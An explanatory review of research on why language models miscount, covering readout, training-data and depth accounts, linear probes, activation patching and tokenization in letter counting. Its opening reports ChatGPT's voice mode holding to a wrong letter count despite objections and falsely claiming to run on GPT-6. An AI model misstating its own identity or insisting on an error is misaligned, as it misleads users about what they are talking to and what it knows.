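# Why neural networks miscount: readout, training data and depth as explanations

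## Why counting is used as a test, and three explanations of failure

Neural networks that write software and prove theorems still get some simple questions wrong, such as how many items a list contains or how often a letter occurs in a word. Most research on these errors concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models read and write text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Researchers agree that the errors are real and repeatable, but they disagree about where the count goes wrong between the input text and the answer.

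One such miscount went viral in September 2026, after the content creator Husk posted a video on the 13th in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen" instead of four. The voice mode spelled the word out letter by letter and Husk objected several times, but the answer stayed at three, as Landymore reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026). The voice mode had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that an older voice model, GPT-Live-1, had answered on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the voice model handles the conversation and can pass harder questions to a stronger model in the background. The voice model did not do this in the video. Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question two months earlier, the day after it came out, and got "two", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI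 Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*.

We can't tell from the video why the count came out wrong. By the later exchanges, the letters had appeared one by one in the conversation, so hidden spelling is a weak explanation for the later answers of "three", but the model may have been repeating its earlier answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-Live-1's internals, so researchers work mostly with open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can record and change, and with simpler counting tasks.

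### What makes counting a clean test

Counting is a symbolic task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, call a problem symbolic if it has a natural, widely accepted formal system behind it. "12 × 4" qualifies. A question about where on a river to hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day does not, since people share no formal system for answering it. For counting the system is tiny. The items are discrete, there is one right answer, and the rule fits on a line:

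z₀ = 0, and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if item i is of the kind being counted and 0 otherwise, and the last z is the answer.

Counting errors are informative because counting follows an exact rule, under which every matching item should change the answer by the same amount, wherever it appears. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) used this rule to test seven models, which saw one letter per conversational turn and then chose which of two target letters had occurred more often. The study regressed the models' final preference on the letters at each position to measure how much each position influenced that preference. When the models answered immediately, the last few letters had far more influence than those in the middle of the sequence, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

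Counting also rules out the usual explanations for a wrong answer. A wrong answer about history may come from a missing fact, and a wrong answer to a word problem from a misreading. Counting the items in a list needs no outside knowledge, because every item is in the input. Dai and Fan (2026) point out in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that when the items are identical, each adds one to the total and no single item records it, so a model cannot read the answer from one position in the input. An experimenter can also make the task one step harder by adding one item.

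Counting tests can be tightly controlled. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models the same 1,300 prompts, each containing a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items and a request for a single integer. Average accuracy on lists of common English words ranged from 30% to 86% across the models. These were open models from 2024 and early 2025, far behind the current best. However, Dai and Fan, who tested 205 models, found that recent frontier models also lose count, though on longer sequences.

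Letter counting is a slightly less clean test because, while a reader sees every letter of "seventeen", a language model may receive the word as one or two tokens, with no separate entry for each e.

### From a list of fruit to the score for "3"

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe its parts in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A short prompt such as "How many items: apple, pear, fig?" is enough to illustrate how they work.

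Software first splits the text into tokens, here perhaps ten: "How", "many", "items", the colon, "apple", a comma, "pear", a comma, "fig" and the question mark. The exact split differs between models. The network then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B, an open model used in much of this research. This list is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network holds at a token's position after a given layer.

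Each layer then does two things at every position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head gives every position up to the current one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The head takes the weighted average of the hidden states there, passes it through a learned matrix, and adds the result to the current hidden state. After that the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the hidden state at one position without looking at any other, and adds its result too. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes:

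h′ = h + attention(h and the hidden states before it)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The additions matter. No layer replaces the hidden state outright. Each one adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

Attention heads could produce a count in two steps. At "pear", a head could use information from "apple" to add a mark meaning roughly "second item". At the question mark, where the answer is due, other heads could collect the marks from all three fruits. Any such steps would be learned in training, not programmed. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process in Qwen3-8B when it counted records scattered through a long text. The hidden states at each record carried a noisy running count, and at the answer position, heads in the middle layers gathered information from the records.

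The output layer turns the final hidden state h at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token the model can write, about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-8B. It stores one list of numbers per token. If u₃ is the list for "3", the logit for "3" is the dot product h · u₃, calculated by multiplying h and u₃ entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities. If "3" has the highest probability, the model prints "3".

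Every attention head and MLP adds its output to h, so the logit for "3" is, ignoring rescaling, a sum of their separate contributions. A late layer can lower that logit after an early layer has raised it.

All this makes up one forward pass, which produces one token. Some models write numbers digit by digit, so "11" takes two passes. Ait Hou and colleagues found a miscount at the second digit. Given a list of 11 items and a first digit "1", Qwen 2.5-32B assigned a probability of 0.885 to "2" as the next digit and 0.111 to the correct "1".

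The forward pass handles all ten positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A position in layer 5 can use what other positions held after layer 4, but nothing they compute later. In Qwen3-8B, this allows 36 rounds of attention and MLP, regardless of the list's length.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

A direct answer contains only the answer, such as "3" or "Total: 8". With written reasoning, also called chain of thought or thinking, the model first produces intermediate text, such as "apple 1, pear 2, fig 3, so 3". This changes a transformer's computation because each written token is added to the input for the next pass. A "2" produced at the last layer is then available from the first layer onward. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes such tokens as a kind of recurrent state, a memory that the network updates as it goes.

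Written reasoning helps most on tasks like counting. Sprague and colleagues collected results from 110 papers and found that it raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning and 12.3 in mathematics. Outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, average scores rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. At the time, users mostly had to ask for written steps. Several newer open models let users turn written reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same weights. A claim that a model "can't count" therefore means little unless we know which mode it ran in.

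### The three accounts

On the **readout account**, the network forms the right count but holds it in a form that its output stage does not use. Suppose each extra item shifts the final hidden state by the same list of numbers, c. The score for a digit token then shifts by c · u, where u is the output layer's list for that digit. If that product is close to zero for every digit, the count can be clearly present in the hidden state but have almost no effect on which digit scores highest. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that this happens in several open models. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, favour another version for letter counting, in which late layers lower the score of a correct answer that earlier layers had built up. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*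 (2026) distinguishes "failures of expression" from failures of representation.

On the **training account**, networks miscount because of what they were trained on. Text contains plenty of digits, but few of them give the total of items that appear on the same page, so training may do little to teach the network to count or to connect the count to its answer. Differences in errors between model families also point to training. Qwen 2.5-32B and OLMo 2-32B are about the same size, yet when Ait Hou and colleagues gave them identical lists, Qwen turned odd lengths into nearby even numbers, while OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-sized integers. A limit common to all transformers of that size would not produce two such different patterns by itself. However, the researchers could not trace OLMo's pattern to anything in its training documents.

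On the **depth account**, networks miscount because they can take too few steps in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) makes the general point that a transformer does a vast amount of work in parallel but only a little in sequence, unless it writes its steps out. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) apply this to counting in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, arguing that the count builds up across layers and loses precision as it grows. The obvious objection is that a network with 36 layers cannot add 300 items one after another but doesn't need to, since attention can take in many items in one step. Xue and colleagues cite constructions in which transformers do count. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that a fixed number of layers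 restricts what one pass can compute, but a limit on long chains of dependent steps does not necessarily limit counting. The depth account is most plausible as a claim about the method trained networks actually use.

The three explanations lead to different expectations. In the table below, a "probe" is a simple model that researchers train to read the count from a network's hidden states.

| Evidence | Readout account | Training account | Depth account |
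|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on wrong answers | True count still legible | Legible if training missed only the link to the answer, otherwise not | True count blurred or absent, above all in long lists |
| Errors as the count grows | Need not rise; may cluster on favoured numbers | Rise where training examples run thin | Rise with the count; deeper networks hold out longer |
| Counting-specific training | A small change to the output stage should do | Large gains, perhaps only on the trained tasks and lengths | Moves the limit without removing it |
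| Written reasoning | Helps if small running counts reach the output more easily than the total | Helps if training included written-out counts | Helps a lot, because each token adds a pass |

Some rows separate the explanations better than others. Probing wrong answers separates them fairly well. In the seven models Ait Hou and colleagues studied, a probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a count that never formed. Error that grows with the count separates them poorly. Shan and colleagues found that median direct-answer accuracy across 12 model groups fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty, in passages of only about a thousand tokens. Limited depth or thin training data on larger counts could produce this decline, but Shan and colleagues attribute it to noise, since the hidden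 states for neighbouring counts lie closer together as counts rise.

### Why one account need not exclude the others

Garcia's argument combines two of these explanations, placing the fault in the readout and its cause in the training data. On this view, the model fails to turn its internal count into the right digits because counting makes up only a small share of the places where digits occur in training text, so training never aligns the count with the digits. Training on arithmetic did not change this mismatch, but training on counting reduced it.

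Different explanations may also apply to different tasks. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in the record-counting test of Shan and colleagues. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off when counting identical items, and found a median gain of zero. Their explanation is that a written note helps only if it identifies a place in the text, as "the Paris record, number 4" does but "the fourth a" in a row of a's does not. A model may therefore fail at one task because it lacks sequential steps and at another because it lacks a usable landmark, and adding layers or tokens would not fix both problems. The same model may also fail for more than one reason. In the six open models whose internals Dai and Fan examined, early layers still tracked the rough size of a count beyond the length at which answers failed, but no layer they examined represented the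 exact count.

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that need different evidence:

- *Can the network represent the count?* This concerns possible weights. A proof or a hand-built transformer can answer it without any trained model.
- *Does it learn to compute the count?* Here one has to train networks, or examine trained ones, and see whether the count appears for lists they have never met.
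- *Does it report the count?* For this researchers have to change the internal count and watch whether the answer follows.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Xue and colleagues assume that transformers can count and conclude from behaviour that direct answers probably lack a finished count. They leave the readout account open because they did not probe the hidden states. Ait Hou and colleagues did probe them, but caution that finding a count with a probe does not prove that the output layer reads the same numbers.

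## How researchers look for a count inside a network

The numbers in a hidden state aren't labeled, so researchers looking for a count run the network on many prompts whose answers they know, save the hidden states and fit a formula that predicts the count from them. To find out whether the network uses the information the formula relies on, they have to change the hidden states partway through a run.

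### Reading the count

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Ait Hou and colleagues saved the hidden state h at the answer position for 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length from 3 to 15. They then fitted a formula with one weight per entry, w, and a constant, b:

prediction = w · h + b

Their method, ridge regression, chooses w and b to make the following total as small as possible, where n is the true count of each list:

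sum of (w · h + b − n)² + α|w|²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a formula with thousands of weights could match all 520 lists perfectly and fail on a new one. The network stays fixed, and the prediction for each list comes from a probe fitted to other lists.

Such a probe is commonly scored in two ways. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the true counts. The stricter score is the share of predictions that round to the correct integer. The two scores can differ widely. If lengths from 3 to 15 are equally common, their variance is 14, so a probe with a typical error of 0.5 has an R² of 1 − 0.25/14, or about 0.98. But if those errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right integer only 68% of the time. A high R² therefore shows that the hidden state tracks the rough size of the list, but not that it holds the exact count.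 For Qwen 2.5-32B, the last-layer probe's predictions correlated with the true count at 0.997, and rounding gave the right integer for 92% of lists.

A classifier probe treats each count as a separate category. Datta and colleagues trained one for each letter and layer. The probe computes scores z = Wh, where W has one row of weights per possible count, and predicts the count with the highest score. It doesn't assume that the counts lie in order along a straight line, but it cannot predict a count missing from its training examples.

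The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the hidden state after an earlier layer, rescales it as the network would at the end, and applies the network's own output layer:

logit of token t = uₜ · normalised h

Here uₜ is the output layer's list for that token, like u₃ for "3". Repeating the calculation at each layer shows where "7" first scores highest and whether another token later overtakes it. The method is less reliable at early layers because the output layer learned to work on final hidden states. An early layer may hold the count in a form that later layers still have to convert, so a low score for "7" there is not evidence that the count is missing.

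### Changing the hidden state

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They run the clean prompt and save its hidden states, then run the corrupted prompt, replacing one of its hidden states with the clean one from the same layer before the later layers run. If that hidden state holds the information that determines the answer, probability should shift from "2" towards "1".

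Datta and colleagues measure the preference, Δ, as the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of the two likeliest wrong answers. They then put the effect on a common scale:

restoration = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching. The patch recovers 1.5 of the 3-point difference, so the restoration score is one half. A score of zero means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means the patched part shifted the output away from the correct answer. The formula is unreliable when Δ barely differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the study kept only pairs that differed by more than 0.5 and in which the clean run favoured the correct answer. This excludes the prompts the model gets most badly wrong.

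Ablation removes something and measures the damage. For an attention head or an MLP, this can mean setting its output to zero. For a direction v of length one in the hidden state, it means subtracting whatever lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering adds to the hidden state instead, with a number β setting the strength:

h′ = h + βv

To steer a network from 8 to 7, researchers can set the steering vector v to the average hidden state for lists of seven minus the average for lists of eight. Ait Hou and colleagues did this and compared the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same size.

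A probe's weights can be the wrong direction for steering, even when the probe recovers the count exactly. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the count plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise. Weights of (1, −1) cancel the noise and recover the count, but an extra item changes only the first entry, while steering along the weights changes both. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their steering directions from averages for this reason. When Ait Hou and colleagues adjusted hidden states so that the probe would output the correct count, this had no useful effect, although steering with averages did change some answers. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the count.

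### A worked example

A network might have a final hidden state with three entries, equal to h = (3, 1, 2) after a list of seven items. The probe has weights (2, 0, 0) and constant 1. The output layer has weights (0, 2, 1) for "7" and (0, 1, 2) for "8".

| Readout | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2×3 + 0×1 + 0×2 + 1 | 7 |
| Logit of "7" | 0×3 + 2×1 + 1×2 | 4 |
| Logit of "8" | 0×3 + 1×1 + 2×2 | 5 |

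The probe reads 7, but the model prints "8". So this hidden state has enough information for a simple formula to produce the right count, but the existing output layer doesn't produce it. Here, the output layer fails because the count has no influence on its choice between the two digits. Raising the first entry from 3 to 3.5 changes the probe's reading to 8 but leaves both logits unchanged.

We could not have learned that from the probe's reading alone. Suppose the output layer's list for "7" began with 0.2 instead of 0. The logit for "7" would be 4.6, still below the 5 for "8", so the probe reading and the wrong answer would be the same. But the count would now raise the logit for "7", just not enough to change the answer. To tell these two cases apart, we need the output layer's weights or an intervention. If the three numbers came from a middle layer, we could conclude even less from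 the probe, because later layers could still use the count.

A successful repair can also mislead researchers. Setting the third entry of the original state to zero changes the logits to 2 for "7" and 1 for "8". This corrects the answer without changing the entry that holds the count. The third entry might only encode a general preference for even numbers.

### How probes mislead

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself and rely little on what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can succeed at the random version only by memorising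 which tag goes with each word.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally good on the real tags, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and random scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Researchers prefer linear probes mainly because they are more selective.

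*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the ideal solver of one is a pure memoriser, which makes the control unlike the language task it is meant to check. Datta and colleagues left control tasks out of their letter-counting study because no word appeared in both their training and test sets, so memorised words could not help. This is a good answer to the worry about memorising, but the probe may still have picked up something that correlates with the count, such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

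Length is an even bigger problem for lists. In the example lists of common words that Ait Hou and colleagues give, every word is one token for Qwen, so 5 items take 5 tokens, 11 items take 11, and each extra item moves the answer one position further along. Transformers need information about position to keep words in order, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that linear probes can read how much text a model still has to write. A probe could therefore score well on such lists by reading the length of the prompt. Shuffling the labels, another common control, would not reveal this, because it breaks their link to length as well as to the count.

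One remedy is to test the probe on lists with a different number of tokens per item. In the same study, one list of 11 random strings takes 49 tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues run this kind of transfer test as one of their controls for Qwen 2.5-32B, but their main probe scores come from common words alone. Another remedy is to hold length fixed. For *RepProbe*, a study of how video models count repeated actions, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) made 10,000 artificial clips that all last four seconds, whether the action repeats once or twenty times.

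When neither is possible, researchers can remove the effect of length statistically. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), probes estimated how many propositions a sentence contains. The sentence's token count alone correlated with the right answer at 0.81, better than two of the three probes. With token count held constant, the probes' estimates still correlated with the answer at between 0.40 and 0.49, so they reflected something besides length, though much less than their raw scores suggested.

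A probe may also work only within the range of its training examples. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its average prediction stayed at about 9.9, and its rounded predictions were wrong at every layer. Gaps inside the range caused much less trouble. A probe trained on every length except one still got more than 70% of the lists of the missing length right, whether that length was 11, 12, 13 or 14. A high score on short lists is therefore not evidence that the network keeps a tally that rises by the same amount with every item, however long the list.

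### Decodable and used

Even if a probe reads the real count, the network may never use that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as from networks trained on sentences that included other tenses. Part of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. Large language models learn from many kinds of text, so they could likewise contain a quantity that rises with the count but serves some other purpose.

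In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT, an earlier language model, still predicted words well. Because any damage to a hidden state might make predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

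Erasing coarse parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while a random removal left it at 89.7%. BERT evidently relied on that information. A probe could also detect whether a phrase began at a word, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the same erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

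*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separate probes to check whether erasing a property, or changing its value, altered that property and left others alone. No method did both well at every layer of BERT, and erasing a property was far less reliable than changing it to a different value. This suggests that turning a 7 into an 8 is a better experiment than trying to delete the count. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, removed the component along the probe's directions in one test and swapped its value in another.

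Later work shows that a probe's weights reveal little about what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of separate features and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports directions that influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B, where the information was often just as readable.

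In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the hidden state at a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but patching that state had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same place, but copying the state at one shape in a two-shape picture to the same shape in a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a hidden state has no part in counting.

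### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Papers on miscounting often report how frequently the probe is right while the model is wrong. Two unrelated error rates can produce this figure, so it is not direct evidence of a count that never reaches the answer. In the tests by Ait Hou and colleagues, the probe for OLMo 2-32B was right on 96.2% of lists and the model on 30.2%. If the two erred independently, the probe would be right and the model wrong on 0.962 × 0.698, or 67.1%, of lists. The actual figure was 66.5%. For all seven models, the actual figure was within about two percentage points of the one expected from independent errors, and the researchers decline to treat the raw figure as evidence.

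Suppose a probe and a model are each right on half of the lists, and their errors are unrelated. The probe would be right and the model wrong on 25% of lists, and the model would be right and the probe wrong on another 25%. The lists where only the probe is right would therefore not show that the network had the right count all along.

The better measure is the probe's accuracy on only the lists the model got wrong, which takes the model's error rate out of the figure. The probe is right on 85% to 96% of these lists, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common true count among the errors. Because errors are concentrated at certain lengths, it also helps to compare lists of the same length. On lists of 11 items, Qwen 2.5-32B was right 5% of the time and its probe was right 85% of the time. However, high accuracy on the model's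 errors doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting prompt length, since a probe that did so would be just as accurate when the model is wrong.

Ait Hou and colleagues add that a second probe, trained to read the model's wrong answer from the same hidden states, scored only 40% to 76%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because when an answer is a single token, the output layer computes it from that hidden state, so the information must be there. In that case, a low score reflects the limits of fitting one straight line to the answers.

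### Is the probe stronger than the output layer?

Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that when a probe finds the correct count but the model answers wrongly, the fault lies on the output side. Their probe and the output layer are both linear maps applied to the final hidden state, apart from some rescaling in the output layer. The probe therefore has no more capacity than the output layer. Any count it finds is in a form the output layer could read, and does not depend on extra computation that the model could not do.

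Although the probe and the output layer have equal capacity, they were trained differently. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained their probe on 1,000 labelled clips to answer one question. Its weights for "7" are used only for that question, whereas the output layer's weights for "7" have to work for times, prices, dates and every other place where a 7 may come next. Equal capacity shows that some set of output weights could read the count, but not that the existing weights do, or that they could be changed to do so without making the network worse at other text. It also doesn't show that the output layer is at fault, because earlier layers could just as well have put the count where the output layer already reads it.

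### Ranking the evidence

Results about an internal count can be ranked by how much they establish:

1. *The count is decodable.* A probe reads it from new examples, including ones the model gets wrong, after controls for memorising and prompt length. This shows that the information is there.
2. *The count is causally effective.* Changing it changes the answer in the expected direction, and a random change of the same size does not. This shows that the network can use it, at least at that layer and position.
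3. *Changing the hidden state is sufficient to repair the answer.* Wrong answers become right on new lists, and answers that were already right stay right.

A repair is most convincing when it can be made without knowing the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched hidden states from a model's written reasoning into its direct-answer run and noted which ones led to the correct answer. They used these to build a direction for each question. Turning the hidden state towards that direction before the model answered raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. However, they had used the correct answers to choose the hidden states for each direction. When they used a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

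## What tokenization hides from a model asked to count letters

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which Sato and Sasano (2026) explain in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* The procedure starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new unit. It repeats this search many thousands of times, including the new units each time, to produce a ranked list of merge rules. To tokenize a word, the software splits it into characters and applies the rules in order of rank. The string "abcd" may become "a" and "bcd" if the rule joining b and c outranks the rule joining c and d, or "ab" and "cd" if it does not.

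GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). The network receives an index number for each token and looks up the corresponding embedding, which is the first hidden state. The index for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's. To count the r's in one pass, the network must have learned that the three tokens contain zero, one and two of them, and must then add these numbers. Researchers disagree about which of these two steps fails.

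### How a network learns spelling it never receives

People seldom write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) therefore compare spelling to common-sense facts, which training text also tends to leave out.

Models still pick up some spelling. Sato and Sasano trained a small neural network, called a probe, to judge from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so the researchers also matched the two halves for length. The probe scored 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on the larger GPT-J, both older models. On a small model the researchers trained themselves, it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. The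 probe tests only whether a letter is present, so it could correctly detect an r in "berry" even if the embedding didn't record that there are two.

Some of this knowledge comes from words that resemble each other in both spelling and meaning, such as "dreams" and "dreaming". When Sato and Sasano replaced every token with its own fixed random string, which breaks that link but keeps the grammar, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. The tokenizer's merge rules are another source. They affect which letters can end one token and begin the next, so a token's usual neighbours provide information about its spelling. Even on text whose letters were all random, the probe scored 58.2%. With whole words as tokens, and so no merge rules, it scored 50.0%, which also shows that the probe's higher scores reflected what the model had learned.

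Cosma and colleagues studied when models learn which letters their tokens contain. They trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involve letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence or reversing the sentence. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer.

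The researchers explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links suddenly join into one connected network. Here each link is a learned fact about one token and one letter. For tokens of a fixed length, the theory predicts that the delay before the jump grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.41. Doubling the vocabulary from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens moved the jump from 180,000 to 260,000 training steps in a model with 45 million parameters, a factor of 1.44, and from 81,000 to 110,000 steps in a model with 150 million parameters, a factor of 1.36.

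Cosma and colleagues also propose adding a small one-layer transformer that encodes the letters of each token. The main network's layers can use its output through attention, and the model still reads and writes ordinary tokens. With 8,192 tokens, a standard model of 10 million parameters had not made the jump after 750,000 steps. With the letter module, which adds 1 million parameters, it made the jump at 77,000 steps. Without the module, the model needed 150 million parameters to do about as well. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the standard model never learned the letter tasks. These are tiny models, though, and none of the 19 tasks involves counting. The experiments show that models are slow to learn spelling from tokens, but they don't show that a model that can spell will count correctly.

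### Putting separators between the letters

In an early test of how tokenization affects counting, *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024), the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the text. They generated random strings of two letters, such as a and b, and asked GPT-4o mini how many a's each contained. They wrote each string in four formats. In an unbroken string, the tokenizer merges groups of two to four letters into single tokens. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, but a letter may share a token with its separator. Quotation marks around each letter give it its own token. In some trials the model reasoned in writing, and the prompt told it to update a running count at every letter.

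| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, written | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters greatly improved accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning. On long unbroken strings, the model did worse when it wrote out the steps than when it answered at once. All the errors there were undercounts, as one would expect if the model missed letters inside merged tokens such as "abaa". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also writing out its steps, scored 50.6% on long unbroken strings and 91.4% when commas separated the letters.

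In direct answers, separators raised accuracy by up to 26 points on short strings but by less than 4 on long ones, where accuracy stayed close to the 3–4% that the researchers give for random guessing. Something other than merged letters must have limited the answers on long strings. Accuracy also depended on the letter. In strings of 80 to 100 quoted letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's 51.9%, although both had their own tokens. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information.

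Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object that separators also lengthen the input and make it less like training text. This is a fair objection, although a comma-separated list may resemble training text more than "abbabaab" does. Results on real words were also less consistent. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tried changes such as inserting, repeating and swapping letters, and found none that helped every model it tested.

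### Errors follow repeated letters

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 unaltered words, and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. Rare words were no harder than common ones. The correlation between word frequency and errors was between −0.05 and 0.02 for every model.

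Models made more errors on words with more repeated letters. Fu and colleagues measured repetition by subtracting the number of distinct letters in a word from its length, which gives 2 for "strawberry". This figure correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. For letters that occur exactly twice in a word, error rates were similar whether both fell in one token or in two different tokens. Since the models usually got single letters right and rarely reported letters that weren't there, Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise letters but not count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

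This goes a little too far. A model that answers "1" for any letter it detects will be right about every letter that occurs once and wrong about every repeated letter, however the tokenizer splits the word. Datta and colleagues found something close to this in small Gemma and Qwen models, which mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". Fu and colleagues themselves mention such a habit as a possible cause. Errors on words with an r in each of two tokens do suggest trouble with adding, because detecting one r per token would be enough to reach two. If both r's are in the same token, the error could still come from missing knowledge about that token.

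Uzan and Pinter ran a larger test with seven models, words of 4 to 10 letters, and number-only answers. Accuracy averaged 77.3% for counting a letter but 32.4% for giving the position of its last occurrence. Counting accuracy fell as the true count rose (average correlation −0.31) and had almost no relation to the number of tokens (−0.05). For position questions, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token containing the letter. These results may mean that embeddings record which letters a token contains better than they record their order.

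The weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of miscounting. When a word is split into more tokens, the tokens are shorter and their letters are easier to recover, but the model has to add up counts from more of them. These two effects could cancel out. Neither study includes a comparison in which the model receives the individual letters as input.

### Models that read one byte at a time

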